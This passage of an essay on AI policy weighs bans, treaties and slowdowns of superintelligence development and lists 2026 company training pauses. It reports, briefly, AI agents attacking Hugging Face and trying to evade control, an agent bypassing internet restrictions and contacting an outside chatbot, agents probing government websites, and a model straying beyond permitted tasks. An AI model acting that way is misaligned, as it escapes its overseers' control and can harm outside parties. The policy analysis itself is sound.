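Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers can test their safety methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but the methods must then work on the first AI that can. They compare this to launching space probes, which still fail in space after thorough testing on the ground, when nobody can reach them for repairs. Engineers can send another probe, but a failure with superintelligence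 would leave nobody alive to try again.

This argument assumes that the first AI able to overpower humanity will be too different from earlier systems for people to learn enough from them. If weaker systems first tried to evade control and failed, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, people could study their methods. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a failed attempt comes from a system too weak to succeed. How much such attempts reveal about a stronger system is an empirical question, but nobody can safely answer it by building one.

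Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an international treaty that would stop anyone from running more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. They would also ban the publication of research that makes AI more efficient. The chip limit needs the research ban because the same chips can do more as software improves. If software became three times as efficient each year, after five years eight chips could do work that would have taken about 1,900 at the start.

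The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories include Hinton and Bengio. The prohibition would not affect most present uses of AI. Scientists would have to reach that consensus without a superintelligence to study. Analysing today's systems would help them reach it, and so help lift the prohibition, if the findings carry over to superintelligence. Otherwise, they could reach it only through a theory of how such minds work.

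Critics of a ban object that rivals would continue in secret and that everyone would lose the benefits of more capable AI. The first objection is serious because a treaty needs at least the United States and China to agree. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, but this is still far from a treaty. President Trump promised the same month never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Inspectors could find large data centres fairly easily but would struggle to find a few chips or a new algorithm.

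Delaying more capable AI could also mean losing large benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If such AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 600,000 more deaths. Even if we count only people alive today, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 13,000. But it could raise that chance if it let a careless developer take the lead. Supporters of the October statement can argue that much of the medical benefit may come from specialised AI, which they do not want to prohibit.

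### Slowing down

Others would let AI development continue, but no faster than people can analyse it. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* made this case in July 2026, as did Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators, coordination between companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and international cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to only the evaluators on its own, while the slowdown, which would be a greater sacrifice for it, depends on its competitors.

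The ways Ord lists to restrict AI that improves AI include limits on how much capabilities may rise each month, compulsory pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on particular methods. The staleness formula gives a rough idea of how strict a limit on the rate of progress would have to be. If a full assessment takes two months to publish and remains the latest for six, it will be eight months out of date when it is replaced. Time horizons would have to take at least eight months to double for the assessment never to describe less than half the present horizon. They would then grow at most 2.8-fold a year instead of eightfold, which is close to their pace before 2024. Regulators would still need a reliable way to measure horizons, and a system with a shorter horizon could be more dangerous in other ways.

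Competition makes a voluntary slowdown hard to sustain. Leading open models trail the best ones by only months on AISI's cyber tasks, so a company that stopped for a year could lose its lead unless others stopped too. Ord expects AI that improves AI to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. That would make being second a greater disadvantage and give companies a stronger reason to keep going. A shared limit on the pace of development would remove some of this pressure, but only if each company could verify that the others were obeying it.

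Companies did pause parts of their work in 2026, mostly after incidents.

| Company | What it stopped | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its external cyber tests, and the riskier settings in which it trains models by reward | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI | Reward-based training of its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reward-based training | 28 August |
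| OpenAI | All other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models, announced by 25 September | When OpenAI is confident that it has added enough safeguards |

Anthropic described its pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI described the delay to its largest run in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Axios reported the two-week pause. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the wider pause followed an incident on 20 September, in which an agent in training bypassed a restriction on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed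 within its permitted tasks in internal tests.

These decisions weaken the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. But each company chose for itself what to stop and when to resume, and outsiders had no agreed test to apply. The August pause also lasted only two weeks, which may be enough to repair a faulty filter or monitor but is far less time than METR needed for its Frontier Risk Report.
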